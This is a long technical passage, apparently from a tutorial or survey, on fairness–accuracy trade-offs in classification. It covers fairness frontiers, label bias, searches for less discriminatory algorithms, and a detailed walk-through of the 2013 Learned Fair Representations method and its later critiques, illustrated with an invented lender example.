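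If the lender does not know the group, the rule uses proxies instead. In the district example, a northerner has a 23% chance of belonging to group A and a southerner a 91% chance. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 45% for northerners and 52% for southerners. This rule uses the district to narrow the gap, whereas the earlier blind classifier's use of the district widened it.

Changing a decision adds more expected mistakes when the prediction was more certain. Refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 expected mistakes, and refusing someone with a 95% chance adds 0.9. Menon and Williamson's formula for the cost of fairness averages these amounts over everyone whose decision changes. A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so each changed decision adds one mistake, as in the table above. A lender with many applicants near its threshold can narrow the gap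 with far fewer added mistakes.

Menon and Williamson call the curve of the smallest possible loss of accuracy against the required level of fairness the fairness frontier. The curve stays at zero until the requirement becomes stricter than what the best unconstrained classifier already achieves, and then it rises. When the requirement is a limit on the parity gap, each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

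The minimum loss of accuracy rises more steeply as the fairness requirement tightens if the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. In one of Menon and Williamson's illustrations, x is a single number between −1 and 1, the outcome is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to the protected group when x is above a cutoff t. At t = 0, the outcome and the group coincide, so removing information about the group also removes information about the outcome. As t increases, they coincide less often, and the same fairness requirement reduces accuracy less. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) found a related pattern for organisations with a limited number of places to give, where the loss was smaller when the groups' base rates were closer.

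Equal opportunity also shifts the thresholds, but the correction multiplies the applicant's chance of repaying instead of being added to the threshold. Meeting this criterion can therefore reduce an imperfect predictor's accuracy.

### The additional cost of using a representation

Menon and Williamson's best classifier has access to all the original features, X. A consumer who receives only the representation Z may not be able to reproduce its decisions. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, call the resulting loss the cost of mistrust. They assume that a consumer with X and a consumer with Z want the same balance between accuracy and fairness, and score both on how well they achieve it. The cost of mistrust is the difference between the best score achievable with X and the best achievable with Z. It is never negative, because anything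 a consumer can do with Z is also possible with X.

The smallest examples involve two equally common types of people whom an encoder makes indistinguishable. In the first, the types have a 70% and a 90% chance of a positive outcome. The best fair classifier would approve both, so merging them doesn't affect the combined score. In the second, the chances are 30% and 50%, and the best fair classifier would approve only the second type. A consumer who sees only Z must treat both types alike, which worsens the combined score by 0.05. An encoder can therefore discard a lot of information without worsening the score, as long as it merges only people who would have received the same decision.

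A producer without outcome data cannot tell which decisions those are. For encoders whose output has the same format as the original data, McNamara and colleagues offer an upper limit that does not require such data:

cost of mistrust ≤ (L_Y + λ L_S) × average distance between X and Z

Here L_Y is the fastest rate at which the chance of a positive outcome can change as the features change, and L_S is the same rate for the chance of belonging to a group. The producer can measure the average distance, but without outcome data it has to assume a value for L_Y. If small changes in the features can greatly alter someone's chance of repaying, the limit is too loose to be useful.

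Changing people's records can also undermine individual fairness. Two similar applicants may end up far apart in Z, so a rule that treats similar records similarly may treat these applicants differently. McNamara and colleagues bound this harm too. If the encoder moves 3% of records by more than a distance ε, at most 6% of randomly chosen pairs can receive decisions whose difference exceeds what the original fairness rule allows by more than 2ε.

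These losses come from the same restriction that stops a consumer from discriminating. A bank that would have used the full data to balance accuracy and fairness responsibly still incurs them, because the safeguard is designed for banks that would not. A trusted organisation that is both the producer and the consumer has little reason to accept the additional loss.

### The best attainable frontier

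Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, extended the threshold result to a broader setting, proving that the best fair rule still uses group thresholds but may have to randomise among people who fall exactly on one. The coin example needs this randomisation because room B has ten coins labelled 0.4 and only two of them should count as heads. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the analysis to decisions with more than two possible outcomes and provides two methods that decide without using the protected attribute.

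In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible decision rule, including those that use the protected attribute. They proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules apply group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of success. The frontier depends on the population, the fairness measure and what the decision maker gains or loses from each outcome. It does not depend on whether an organisation changes its data, training objective or finished model, so a fair representation can at best reach the same frontier as the other methods.

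Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so the rule approves people with a lower chance of success and refuses those with a higher one. For example, a lender that wants predictive parity may have to refuse the most reliable applicants in one group to lower the repayment rate among that group's approved borrowers. Few applicants would consider this fair, even though no other rule achieves the same parity at a lower cost to the lender.

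Wilms and Heitz connect the frontier to discrimination law, where a court may ask whether an organisation could have met its goals with less inequality. If the organisation's current rule lies well inside the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists in principle. Knowing how the probabilities of success are distributed within each group is enough to find the frontier, even without an accurate prediction for each individual.

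*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier from similar information. The method needs only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person's outcome is positive. For a given λ, it calculates the two group thresholds, then the expected error rate and fairness gap they produce. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the frontier without training a new classifier. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for the thresholds, with a single adjustable number that moves the classifier along the frontier.

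Sharma and colleagues tested their estimate on synthetic data with known probabilities, on images that several people had labelled, and on Adult. The estimate had lower error at a given level of unfairness than three of the four other methods. The exception, MIFPO, calculates a different lower limit that may be impossible to reach. Many of the other methods fell short of the best possible accuracy even without a fairness constraint, so some of the error that seemed to come from enforcing fairness was ordinary prediction error.

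Small groups make the frontier harder to estimate. For a fixed λ and precision, the sample size that guarantees an accurate demographic parity threshold grows with the inverse fourth power of the group's share of the population, so halving the share multiplies the sample size by sixteen. The estimate also depends on the quality of the soft labels. For Adult, these came from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A model that predicts income better could achieve a lower error rate than the estimated frontier allows.

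## When the apparent cost is small or not real

Each error counted so far is a disagreement with the recorded outcome, so if the records are wrong, some of these errors may be correct decisions. Suppose a bookkeeping fault listed half of the group B borrowers who repaid as having failed to repay. The records show 60 repayers in group B, but there were 120, so the true base rate is 40%, the same as in group A. A lender that approves 40% of each group appears to make 60 wrong decisions, all of them loans to people in group B who are recorded as not repaying. If the records are wrong about those 60 people, all 60 decisions are correct and parity does not reduce accuracy.

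The lender still has to find those 60 people among the 240 recorded non-repayers in group B. If it picks 60 at random, it will find about 15 of them. It then makes 90 real mistakes, approving 45 bad borrowers and refusing 45 good ones, compared with 60 if it had followed the records. The extra approvals reduce real errors only if more than half of them go to good borrowers. Levelling down, by approving only 20% of each group, appeared to cause 140 mistakes, all in group A. It also refuses 60 good borrowers in group B, so the real number is 200.

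### When a fairness constraint corrects the data

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) distinguish label bias from selection bias. Label bias occurs when something irrelevant, such as group membership, influences the recorded outcome. Selection bias occurs when the sampling method creates a correlation that does not exist in the wider population. Lenders are prone to selection bias because they observe repayment only for the people they approved.

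Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint can undo such bias. In their model, the data on group A are correct, but some of group B's positive examples go missing at random, or get recorded as negative at random, or both. The learning algorithm has only these distorted data, and among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint on them, it picks the one with the fewest recorded errors. The constraint succeeds if that classifier is also the best one for the true population.

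The results depend on strong assumptions. The best classifier must approve the same share of both groups and have the same error rate, η, in both, with its errors spread evenly over the people it approves and refuses. These conditions imply that the true base rates are equal. The results also assume unlimited training data.

Without a constraint, the algorithm can refuse everyone in a group whom the best classifier would approve. Suppose the best classifier would approve 90 people in group B, of whom 60 are good borrowers and 30 are not. If half of the good borrowers are wrongly recorded as bad, the data contain 30 people labelled good and 60 labelled bad, and refusing all 90 minimises the recorded errors.

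Equal opportunity can prevent this. Random relabelling removes the same proportion of good borrowers everywhere, so the best classifier still approves the same share of recorded repayers in each group and passes the test. A classifier that refused everyone in group B would have to refuse everyone in group A as well, which adds too many errors if group A is large. With r for group B's share of the population and ν for the share of its positives recorded as negative, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier from label bias if

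(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

For the invented lender, r = 0.3 and ν = 0.5, so the condition holds whenever the best classifier is wrong less than 41% of the time. Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with two other corrections, equalized odds and reweighting. Reweighting counts group B's recorded positives more heavily until their share matches group A's.

| Correction | Positives missing | Positives recorded as negative | Both |
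|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under conditions | Recovers, under conditions | Recovers, under conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because the relabelled borrowers count as false positives when the best classifier classifies them correctly. The classifier's false positive rate therefore appears higher in group B, and the constraint rules it out.

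Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity for every kind of bias they consider, but the failure they work out involves positive examples missing from the data. Suppose the best classifier approves exactly the good half of group B, and half of those people drop out of the data. The classifier now approves only a third of the people who remain, so it fails the parity test. Relabelling removes nobody, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups. In their model, parity then recovers that classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity does. A lender that wants to justify parity this way therefore needs to know which kind of bias its data has.

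*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other fairness constraints, kinds of bias and populations. For equal opportunity, the general version requires the most accurate classifier to be fair and robust. If the fairest and the most accurate classifiers differ in the true population, correcting the records does not remove the trade-off.

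### Scoring the same classifiers twice

Wick and colleagues tested the argument by simulation, since real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of outcomes. They generated some data in which the true outcomes were unrelated to group. They also took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and added label bias of varying strength. They trained several classifiers on the biased outcomes and scored each one against both the biased and the unbiased outcomes.

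The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary classifier when measured against the biased outcomes, which is the usual finding. They were more accurate when measured against the unbiased outcomes, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. This result depends on the groups having equal true base rates, which Wick and colleagues arranged for COMPAS by subsampling the test data. When they kept the difference in base rates, enforcing parity reduced accuracy if the label bias was small and improved it only if the bias was large.

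When selection bias left few positive examples from the protected group in the training data, two of the fair methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A third method enforced parity on a separate, unlabelled sample free of selection bias, and stayed both fair and accurate. Reviewers for NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

*ABCFair* (2024) repeated the comparison on a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels lost accuracy as they gained fairness when scored on biased labels, but gained both when scored on unbiased ones. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a producer that picks a method by its accuracy on biased labels could pick the wrong one.

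### Why an ideal dataset proves little

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the features. They assume the outcomes are correct but the features separate qualified and unqualified candidates less clearly in the disadvantaged group. In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Qualified candidates average 4 in each group, while unqualified candidates average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group.

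If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These cutoffs wrongly reject 2.3% and 6.7% of their qualified candidates, respectively. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 achieves equal opportunity, but it admits more unqualified candidates and raises the disadvantaged group's overall error rate from 6.7% to about 9.1%.

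Dutta and colleagues prove that an ideal population always exists in which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, it is one where unqualified candidates in the disadvantaged group also average 0, which makes 2 the best cutoff for everyone. They conclude that accuracy should be measured against ideal data. But such a population always exists, so finding one is not evidence that the actual data are biased. Dutta and colleagues also note that there is more than one ideal population, so someone has to choose one, and the choice determines how accurate the classifier appears.

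Their other proposal, collecting another feature, does not depend on an imagined population. The new feature improves the separation if it adds information about the outcome that the existing features lack. For example, a second, independent exam on which qualified candidates in the disadvantaged group average one point more would cut that group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### What would establish label bias

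Label bias is usually unmeasured, so anyone can invoke it to excuse any loss of accuracy. A lender whose parity rule appears to produce many defaults could always reply that the default records are wrong. The uncertainty also affects claims that a model is fair. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined risk scores trained on arrests when the outcome of interest was offending. They varied the assumed error rate in the records and checked whether the conclusions about fairness held. Even small biases could call those conclusions into question. This kind of analysis shows how much label bias an argument depends on, which can then be compared with evidence of the actual bias.

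The most direct evidence is a second, more reliable measurement of the same outcome. The invented lender could draw 60 of group B's 240 recorded non-repayers at random and check their bank statements. If the bookkeeping explanation is right, about 15 should turn out to have repaid. The lender would have to check group A too. If half of group A's good borrowers had also been wrongly recorded as non-repayers, the true base rates would be 80% for group A and 40% for group B, a wider gap than in the records.

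Existing data can sometimes count against a claim of label bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that label bias makes outcomes less certain. If the fault mislabeled half of group B's good borrowers at random, no identifiable set of applicants in group B could have an underlying rate of recorded repayment above 50%. A large set with a recorded rate of 80% would refute that account, but the fault could still have affected only certain branches.

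*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for suspect records by tracing a model's wrong predictions back to the training examples that most influenced them. Its tests used handwritten digits and chest X-rays with labels the researchers had flipped themselves, so they do not show how well the method finds bias of an unknown form. To check for selection bias, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

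### Choosing a fixed number of people

The loss of accuracy can also be small when the records are treated as accurate. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

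| Setting | Outcome to predict | Cases chosen | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | Race |
| Housing inspections, San José | Violation within a year | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | Not returning next year | 10,000 students | Over-age and other students |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Not fully funded in four months | 1,000 projects | School poverty |

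The study measured accuracy as precision, the share of chosen cases that had the predicted outcome. It measured fairness as the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, which is the equal opportunity criterion. To equalise these rates, the study set a separate threshold for each group using data from one period, kept the total number of chosen cases fixed, and tested the thresholds on a later period.

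Before the adjustment, the disparities ranged from 50% in the Kansas programme, where white people had the higher true positive rate, to as much as 250% among the students. The adjustment greatly reduced them and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With only 5 to 10 test periods per setting, the tests could miss a small loss, so the size of the changes is better evidence.

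The fixed number of places helps explain this. If the invented lender has money for only 170 loans and can predict repayment perfectly, it can lend to 119 good borrowers in group A and 51 in group B, which is 17% of each group. It has to refuse 170 of the 340 good borrowers whichever ones it picks, so parity adds no mistakes. The lower bound on error still holds, but the shortage of money already causes at least that much error.

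With an imperfect predictor, changing borderline decisions again reduces accuracy the least. Replacing 20 people who have a 60% chance with 20 who have a 57% chance lowers the precision of a list of 500 by about 0.1 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesize that equity could reduce precision more on a longer list, because it would require larger changes to the thresholds, but they found no loss of precision at any list length they tried in the Kansas data. The loss could also be larger if a model predicts much worse for one group.

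### Models that can still improve

A model inside the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate because it does not yet make the best use of the data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a classifier must be before closing the gap necessarily reduces its performance. For the invented lender, this limit is the 6% minimum error rate under parity. The equalized-odds classifier's error rate is more than twice that, so an equally accurate rule with no gap must exist. The lender may not be able to find this rule, because the proof uses everyone's true outcome, which no lender has in advance.

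Developers can look for better models by retraining. Changing the random seed or the sample of training data often yields a model with similar accuracy that makes different decisions about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. Laufer and colleagues picked the model with the smallest approval gap from up to 100 retrained ones, then tested it on fresh data. On the Adult dataset, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1 or less for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more accurate on the study's performance measure, while logistic regression became worse. On the German credit data, where the initial gap was small, the search did not significantly reduce it.

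This search has a practical use in American discrimination law. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how an employment case usually proceeds. A claimant shows that a neutral-looking practice has unequal effects, the employer defends it as a business necessity, and the claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for such alternatives themselves.

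Federal pressure to do so has weakened. The Federal Trade Commission has reportedly stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects, as other agencies had done (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October 2026 two organisations sued over the consumer finance bureau's narrowing of its fair-lending rules, according to a press release from a group that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

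*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a firm should stop retraining its model in search of a smaller approval gap. After each retraining, the developer calculates an upper limit on how much one more model is likely to narrow the gap, and stops when that improvement is worth less than the cost of training the model. On three public datasets, the approval gaps of retrained models often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The training samples had only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders hold. The limit also applies only to the chosen training procedure, so a different set of features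 might still produce a better model.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap between groups on another, because it memorises the people in them. An alternative model therefore has to be tested on data that nobody used to find it, and by the time a case reaches court there may be none left. Even testing on fresh data does not reliably identify the best model. On the German data, the model that Laufer and colleagues picked had the smallest gap less than 2% of the time, so a firm acting in good faith will often reject models that later prove fairer.

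"Equally accurate" also has no settled meaning. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some financial institutions accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model, while others accept anything that outperforms an earlier version. A claimant outside the firm usually lacks the data and computing power to train an alternative model. Cen and colleagues therefore estimate the frontier for a large model from as few as seven small ones, though they have tested this only on synthetic data. Lenders also know repayment outcomes only for approved applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a better alternative exists under that limitation.

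## The 2013 prototype method, step by step

A producer that chooses demographic parity and accepts the trade-off with accuracy still has to find an encoder. Zemel and colleagues proposed learning one from data with a method they named Learned Fair Representations (LFR). LFR describes each person by their resemblance to a small set of invented people, and adjusts the invented people until both groups resemble them equally on average.

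### Assigning people to prototypes

Each invented person is a prototype, v_k, which is a list of feature values in the same format as a real record. The producer decides how many prototypes to use, K, and the algorithm chooses their feature values. A person with features x then gets a weight for each prototype:

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / [ exp(−d(x, v_1)) + … + exp(−d(x, v_K)) ]

Here d measures distance, so closer prototypes get larger weights. The K weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can also be read as probabilities. In that reading, the encoder sends each person to one prototype at random, picking prototype k with probability M_k(x).

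Suppose the invented lender uses two prototypes, with yearly incomes of $50,000 and $20,000. An applicant at distance 1 from the first and distance 2 from the second gets weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Ordinary clustering would put this applicant entirely in the first cluster. Soft assignment keeps some information about how close the applicant is to the second prototype. The weights also change smoothly as the prototypes move, which makes the fitting easier.

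### The three losses

The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

The parity loss, L_z, compares the groups' average weights on each prototype and adds up the differences:

L_z = Σ_k | average of M_k in group A − average of M_k in group B |

The reconstruction loss, L_x, measures how far the rebuilt records are from the originals. The algorithm rebuilds each record as an average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's weights, and adds up the squared errors. The applicant above would get a rebuilt income of 0.73 × $50,000 + 0.27 × $20,000, or about $42,000. If the real income is $45,000, the square of the difference, about $3,000, is added to the loss.

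The prediction loss, L_y, measures how well the weights predict the recorded outcome. Each prototype has a score, w_k, between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of a positive outcome is the weighted average of these scores:

ŷ = Σ_k M_k(x) w_k

With prototype scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the applicant's score ŷ is 0.71. The loss is −log ŷ for someone who repaid and −log(1 − ŷ) for someone who did not, so a confident wrong prediction adds far more to the loss than a wrong one near 0.5.

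The parity loss L_z limits the difference in average scores between the groups, even though its formula does not include decisions. A group's average score is the sum, over all prototypes, of its average weight on each prototype times that prototype's score, w_k. If the groups have the same average weights, they also have the same average score, whatever the values of w_k. Otherwise, the gap in average scores is at most half of L_z.

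### A separate distance for each group

The algorithm also learns which features should count most when it measures distance:

d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)²

A larger α_i makes differences in feature i matter more. Each group has its own α values, because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. Zemel and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where good grades in economics might predict success in one community and excellence in sports might predict it in another. In their experiment on the Adult income data, "never married" was the feature whose importance differed most between the sexes, and it counted for more among women.

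This flexibility means that the encoder needs each new applicant's group as an input, which creates a legal difficulty. It also weakens the method's claim to individual fairness. Within a group, people with similar records get similar weights, but two people with identical records can get different weights if they belong to different groups.

Zemel and colleagues fitted the model with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to lower the loss. They fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried five values of A_y between 0.1 and 10. For A_z they tried the same five values and zero, which makes 30 combinations. These weights are hard to compare across datasets because L_z can never exceed 2, while the other two losses, as the paper defines them, add up errors over everyone in the training data. The same A_z therefore gives parity less relative weight when the dataset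 is larger.

### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets, which many later papers have reused.

| Dataset | People | Attributes | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

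The health data came from a prize contest to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital. Zemel and colleagues simplified this to a yes-or-no outcome and used the features the winning team had built.

"Learning Fair Representations" compared LFR with three other methods. The first was ordinary logistic regression, with no adjustment for fairness. The second added a penalty for predictions that carry information about the protected attribute. The third, fair naive Bayes, trains a simple probabilistic classifier on outcomes altered to equalise the groups' base rates.

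The choice of settings for each method affects the comparison. Zemel and colleagues chose them using validation data, separate from the training and test data, under two rules. The first was to minimize discrimination, and the second was to maximize accuracy minus discrimination. They defined discrimination as the difference between the groups' average predictions, and accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between prediction and outcome. LFR's predictions are scores between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.7 for a borrower who repaid counts as 70% correct.

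LFR reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets under both rules while keeping accuracy fairly high. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the larger health dataset. The penalised logistic regression was more consistent but did not match LFR overall. Zemel and colleagues found LFR's advantage surprising because it does not directly minimise discrimination in the predictions and must also preserve information about the records.

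LFR also gave the most consistent predictions, meaning that people with similar records got similar scores. But a model that gives everybody the same score would do perfectly on both this measure and the first selection rule, because it has perfect consistency and no discrimination. Such a model can also have high accuracy. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) used the same health data in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and noted that only 15% of the patients went to hospital. All the classifiers they tested appeared to predict "no hospital" for every patient, which is right 85% of the time.

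Zemel and colleagues tested how much group information remained by training a linear model to predict the protected attribute from the prototype weights. Its accuracy was much closer to guessing than that of a similar model trained on the original features. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference between men's and women's average weights on any prototype was 0.0027. They concluded that the representation had "essentially forgotten" the protected attribute.

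They also tested the representation on a second task. They removed age from the Adult data, fitted LFR with sex as the protected attribute and income as the outcome, and then trained a linear model to predict age from the prototype weights. Compared with a linear model trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. The small loss of accuracy is the more informative result, because the encoder had not been fitted to predict age. The small parity loss nearly guaranteed the drop in discrimination, because any linear model gives two groups the same average prediction when their average prototype weights match. The test was narrow, with only one new task and a linear model, and later researchers tested reuse on new tasks more systematically.

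### When the averages match but the decisions do not

A lender usually approves everyone above a threshold, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the encoder gives the invented lender's applicants these weights:

| Applicants | Prototype weights | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 in group A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | Approve |
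| 150 in group B | 1 and 0 | 0.9 | Approve |
| 150 in group B | 0 and 1 | 0.2 | Refuse |

Both groups have an average weight of 0.5 on each prototype, so the parity loss is zero. Both also have an average score of 0.55, so discrimination as Zemel and colleagues measured it is zero as well. Yet the lender approves all of group A and half of group B, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. The producer does not control the lender's threshold, and raising it to 0.6 reverses the gap, because the lender then approves nobody in group A and still approves half of group B.

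The weights also reveal everyone's group, because anyone with two equal weights belongs to group A and everyone else belongs to group B. A linear model could not separate the groups, since group B's weights lie equally far on either side of group A's, so the check in the 2013 paper would have missed this. Louizos and colleagues described the weakness in general terms, noting that the parity loss compares only the groups' averages and not how the weights vary within each group.

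They found signs of it in real data too. On the Adult dataset, their own version of LFR, with 50 prototypes, had the best accuracy and the least discrimination of the methods they compared. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can detect non-linear patterns, could still recover information about the protected attribute from the representation.

The guarantee does hold if the producer releases one randomly drawn prototype per person instead of the list of weights. In the example, about half of each group would then land on each prototype, and any rule based on the prototype alone would approve both groups at about the same rate. With ten prototypes, for example, the measured imbalance of 0.0027 would limit the statistical distance between men and women to 0.0135, and no consumer's parity gap could be larger than that on average. But because the draw is random, two people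 in group A with the same weights could land on different prototypes, and one would get a loan while the other did not.

A lender could reach the same average approval rates by using each score as the probability of approval. This would give both groups an expected approval rate of 55%, but it relies on the consumer's cooperation, which the two-party design was meant to avoid.

### What later methods kept

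Later work kept the division of labour between producer and consumer. Madras and colleagues, whose team included two of the 2013 authors, also designed their encoder for third parties with unknown objectives. In November 2026, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues sought representations that people could reuse for unknown tasks in *KINDER*. Like the 2013 method, theirs uses "prototypes", but these are averages of each protected group's data, and the method removes the directions in which the averages differ.

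Later methods also kept the three-part objective. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) kept a weighted sum of reconstruction, prediction and group-information losses, but replaced the comparison of averages with a neural network that tries to predict the protected attribute from the representation. Louizos and colleagues used a penalty that compares the groups' whole distributions.

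Both papers replaced the prototypes with neural encoders, because prototypes restrict what a representation can express. LFR can rebuild a record only as an average of its prototypes. This may be adequate for income and debt, but an average of several template photographs reproduces a face poorly. Edwards and Storkey also found that LFR was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck during training. They got good results from it with 100 runs per method, but their own method balanced accuracy and discrimination better across most of the range they tested.

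The idea of a small, finite representation has outlasted the prototypes. The encoder in *FARE* puts each person into one of k cells, few enough that the producer can count how often each group lands in each cell and calculate a limit on unfairness. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) lists random and coarsely rounded representations as the kinds that researchers currently understand to reduce information. LFR's list of exact weights is neither random nor coarse, though a randomly drawn prototype would be both.

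The datasets are also still used. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) calls Adult the most fundamental benchmark in fairness and also reports results on the German and health data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) warned that Adult, drawn from a 1994 census survey, has quirks that limit how far results on it apply elsewhere. They built newer census datasets to supplement it.

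### The method as a baseline today

Recent papers mostly use LFR as a baseline for newer methods, and it often does badly. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, re-implemented it and checked that their version reproduced the published accuracy and discrimination on Adult and German credit. They compared it with their own method, which searches for a small, interpretable correction to past human decisions. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

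| Dataset | LFR gap | LFR accuracy | Newer method's gap | Newer method's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.015 | 0.59 | 0.024 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Adult income | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.77 | about 0.76 |
| Heritage Health | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A constant prediction has no gap and beats LFR on these two measures on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LFR, because this accuracy measure penalises cautious scores even when they rank people correctly. But it still shows that a small gap and decent accuracy are weak evidence that a representation has kept anything useful.

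Ravishankar and colleagues also tested cases where discrimination occurs after the decision. For example, a housing agency might give out vouchers equally while landlords turn away more applicants from one group. LFR can equalise the vouchers but not the housing people end up with. When the later bias added to the decision-maker's own, LFR left a gap of 0.12 in the final outcome on the Adult dataset, compared with 0.07 for the newer method.

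In other studies LFR came close to giving everyone the same prediction. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, used a version that also produces new outcome labels. The number of positive labels fell from 11,687 to 4,664 on Adult and from 2,795 to 161 on COMPAS, while on German credit all 1,000 labels became positive. On COMPAS, the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but only because so few positives remained, and one group's rate stayed at 79% of the other's. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) combined LFR with a neural network and got perfect scores on several fairness measures. However, the combined model's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was 0.5, no better than a constant prediction.

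*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares LFR with a lightweight neural network that learns from many synthetic tables in advance and then encodes a new dataset without further training. On income data from Alabama, with sex as the protected attribute, classifiers trained on the network's output had a better combination of accuracy and fairness than classifiers trained on LFR's. LFR also had to be refitted for each task.

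Some of these poor results may come from the settings, which differ considerably between implementations of LFR. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness research, uses five prototypes by default and sets the loss weights to 0.01 for reconstruction, 1 for prediction and 50 for parity. Fairlearn, the library that Kenfack and colleagues used, defaults to two prototypes and sets all three loss weights to 1. Because two prototype weights must add up to 1, one determines the other, so with these defaults a consumer would receive a person's entire record as a single number.

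## Removing group information from neural networks

The methods that replaced prototypes use a neural network as the encoder. A neural network is a chain of layers that each compute weighted sums of their inputs and pass them through a simple non-linear function. It can turn a photograph, a text or a row of a table into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which serves as Z. At each training step, the algorithm takes a random batch of records, calculates the loss on that batch and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

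Researchers have added various fairness terms to the loss to catch patterns that the 2013 parity loss missed. These terms use a second network that predicts the group, a distance between the groups' distributions, or an estimate of how much information the representation Z carries about the group S. Other researchers leave the training unchanged and edit the embeddings of a trained network.

### Training against an adversary

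Edwards and Storkey train four networks together. The encoder produces Z, the decoder rebuilds the original record from Z, and the predictor estimates Y from Z. The fourth network, the adversary, estimates from Z the probability that the person belongs to each group. The loss is

L = α × reconstruction error + β × D + γ × prediction error

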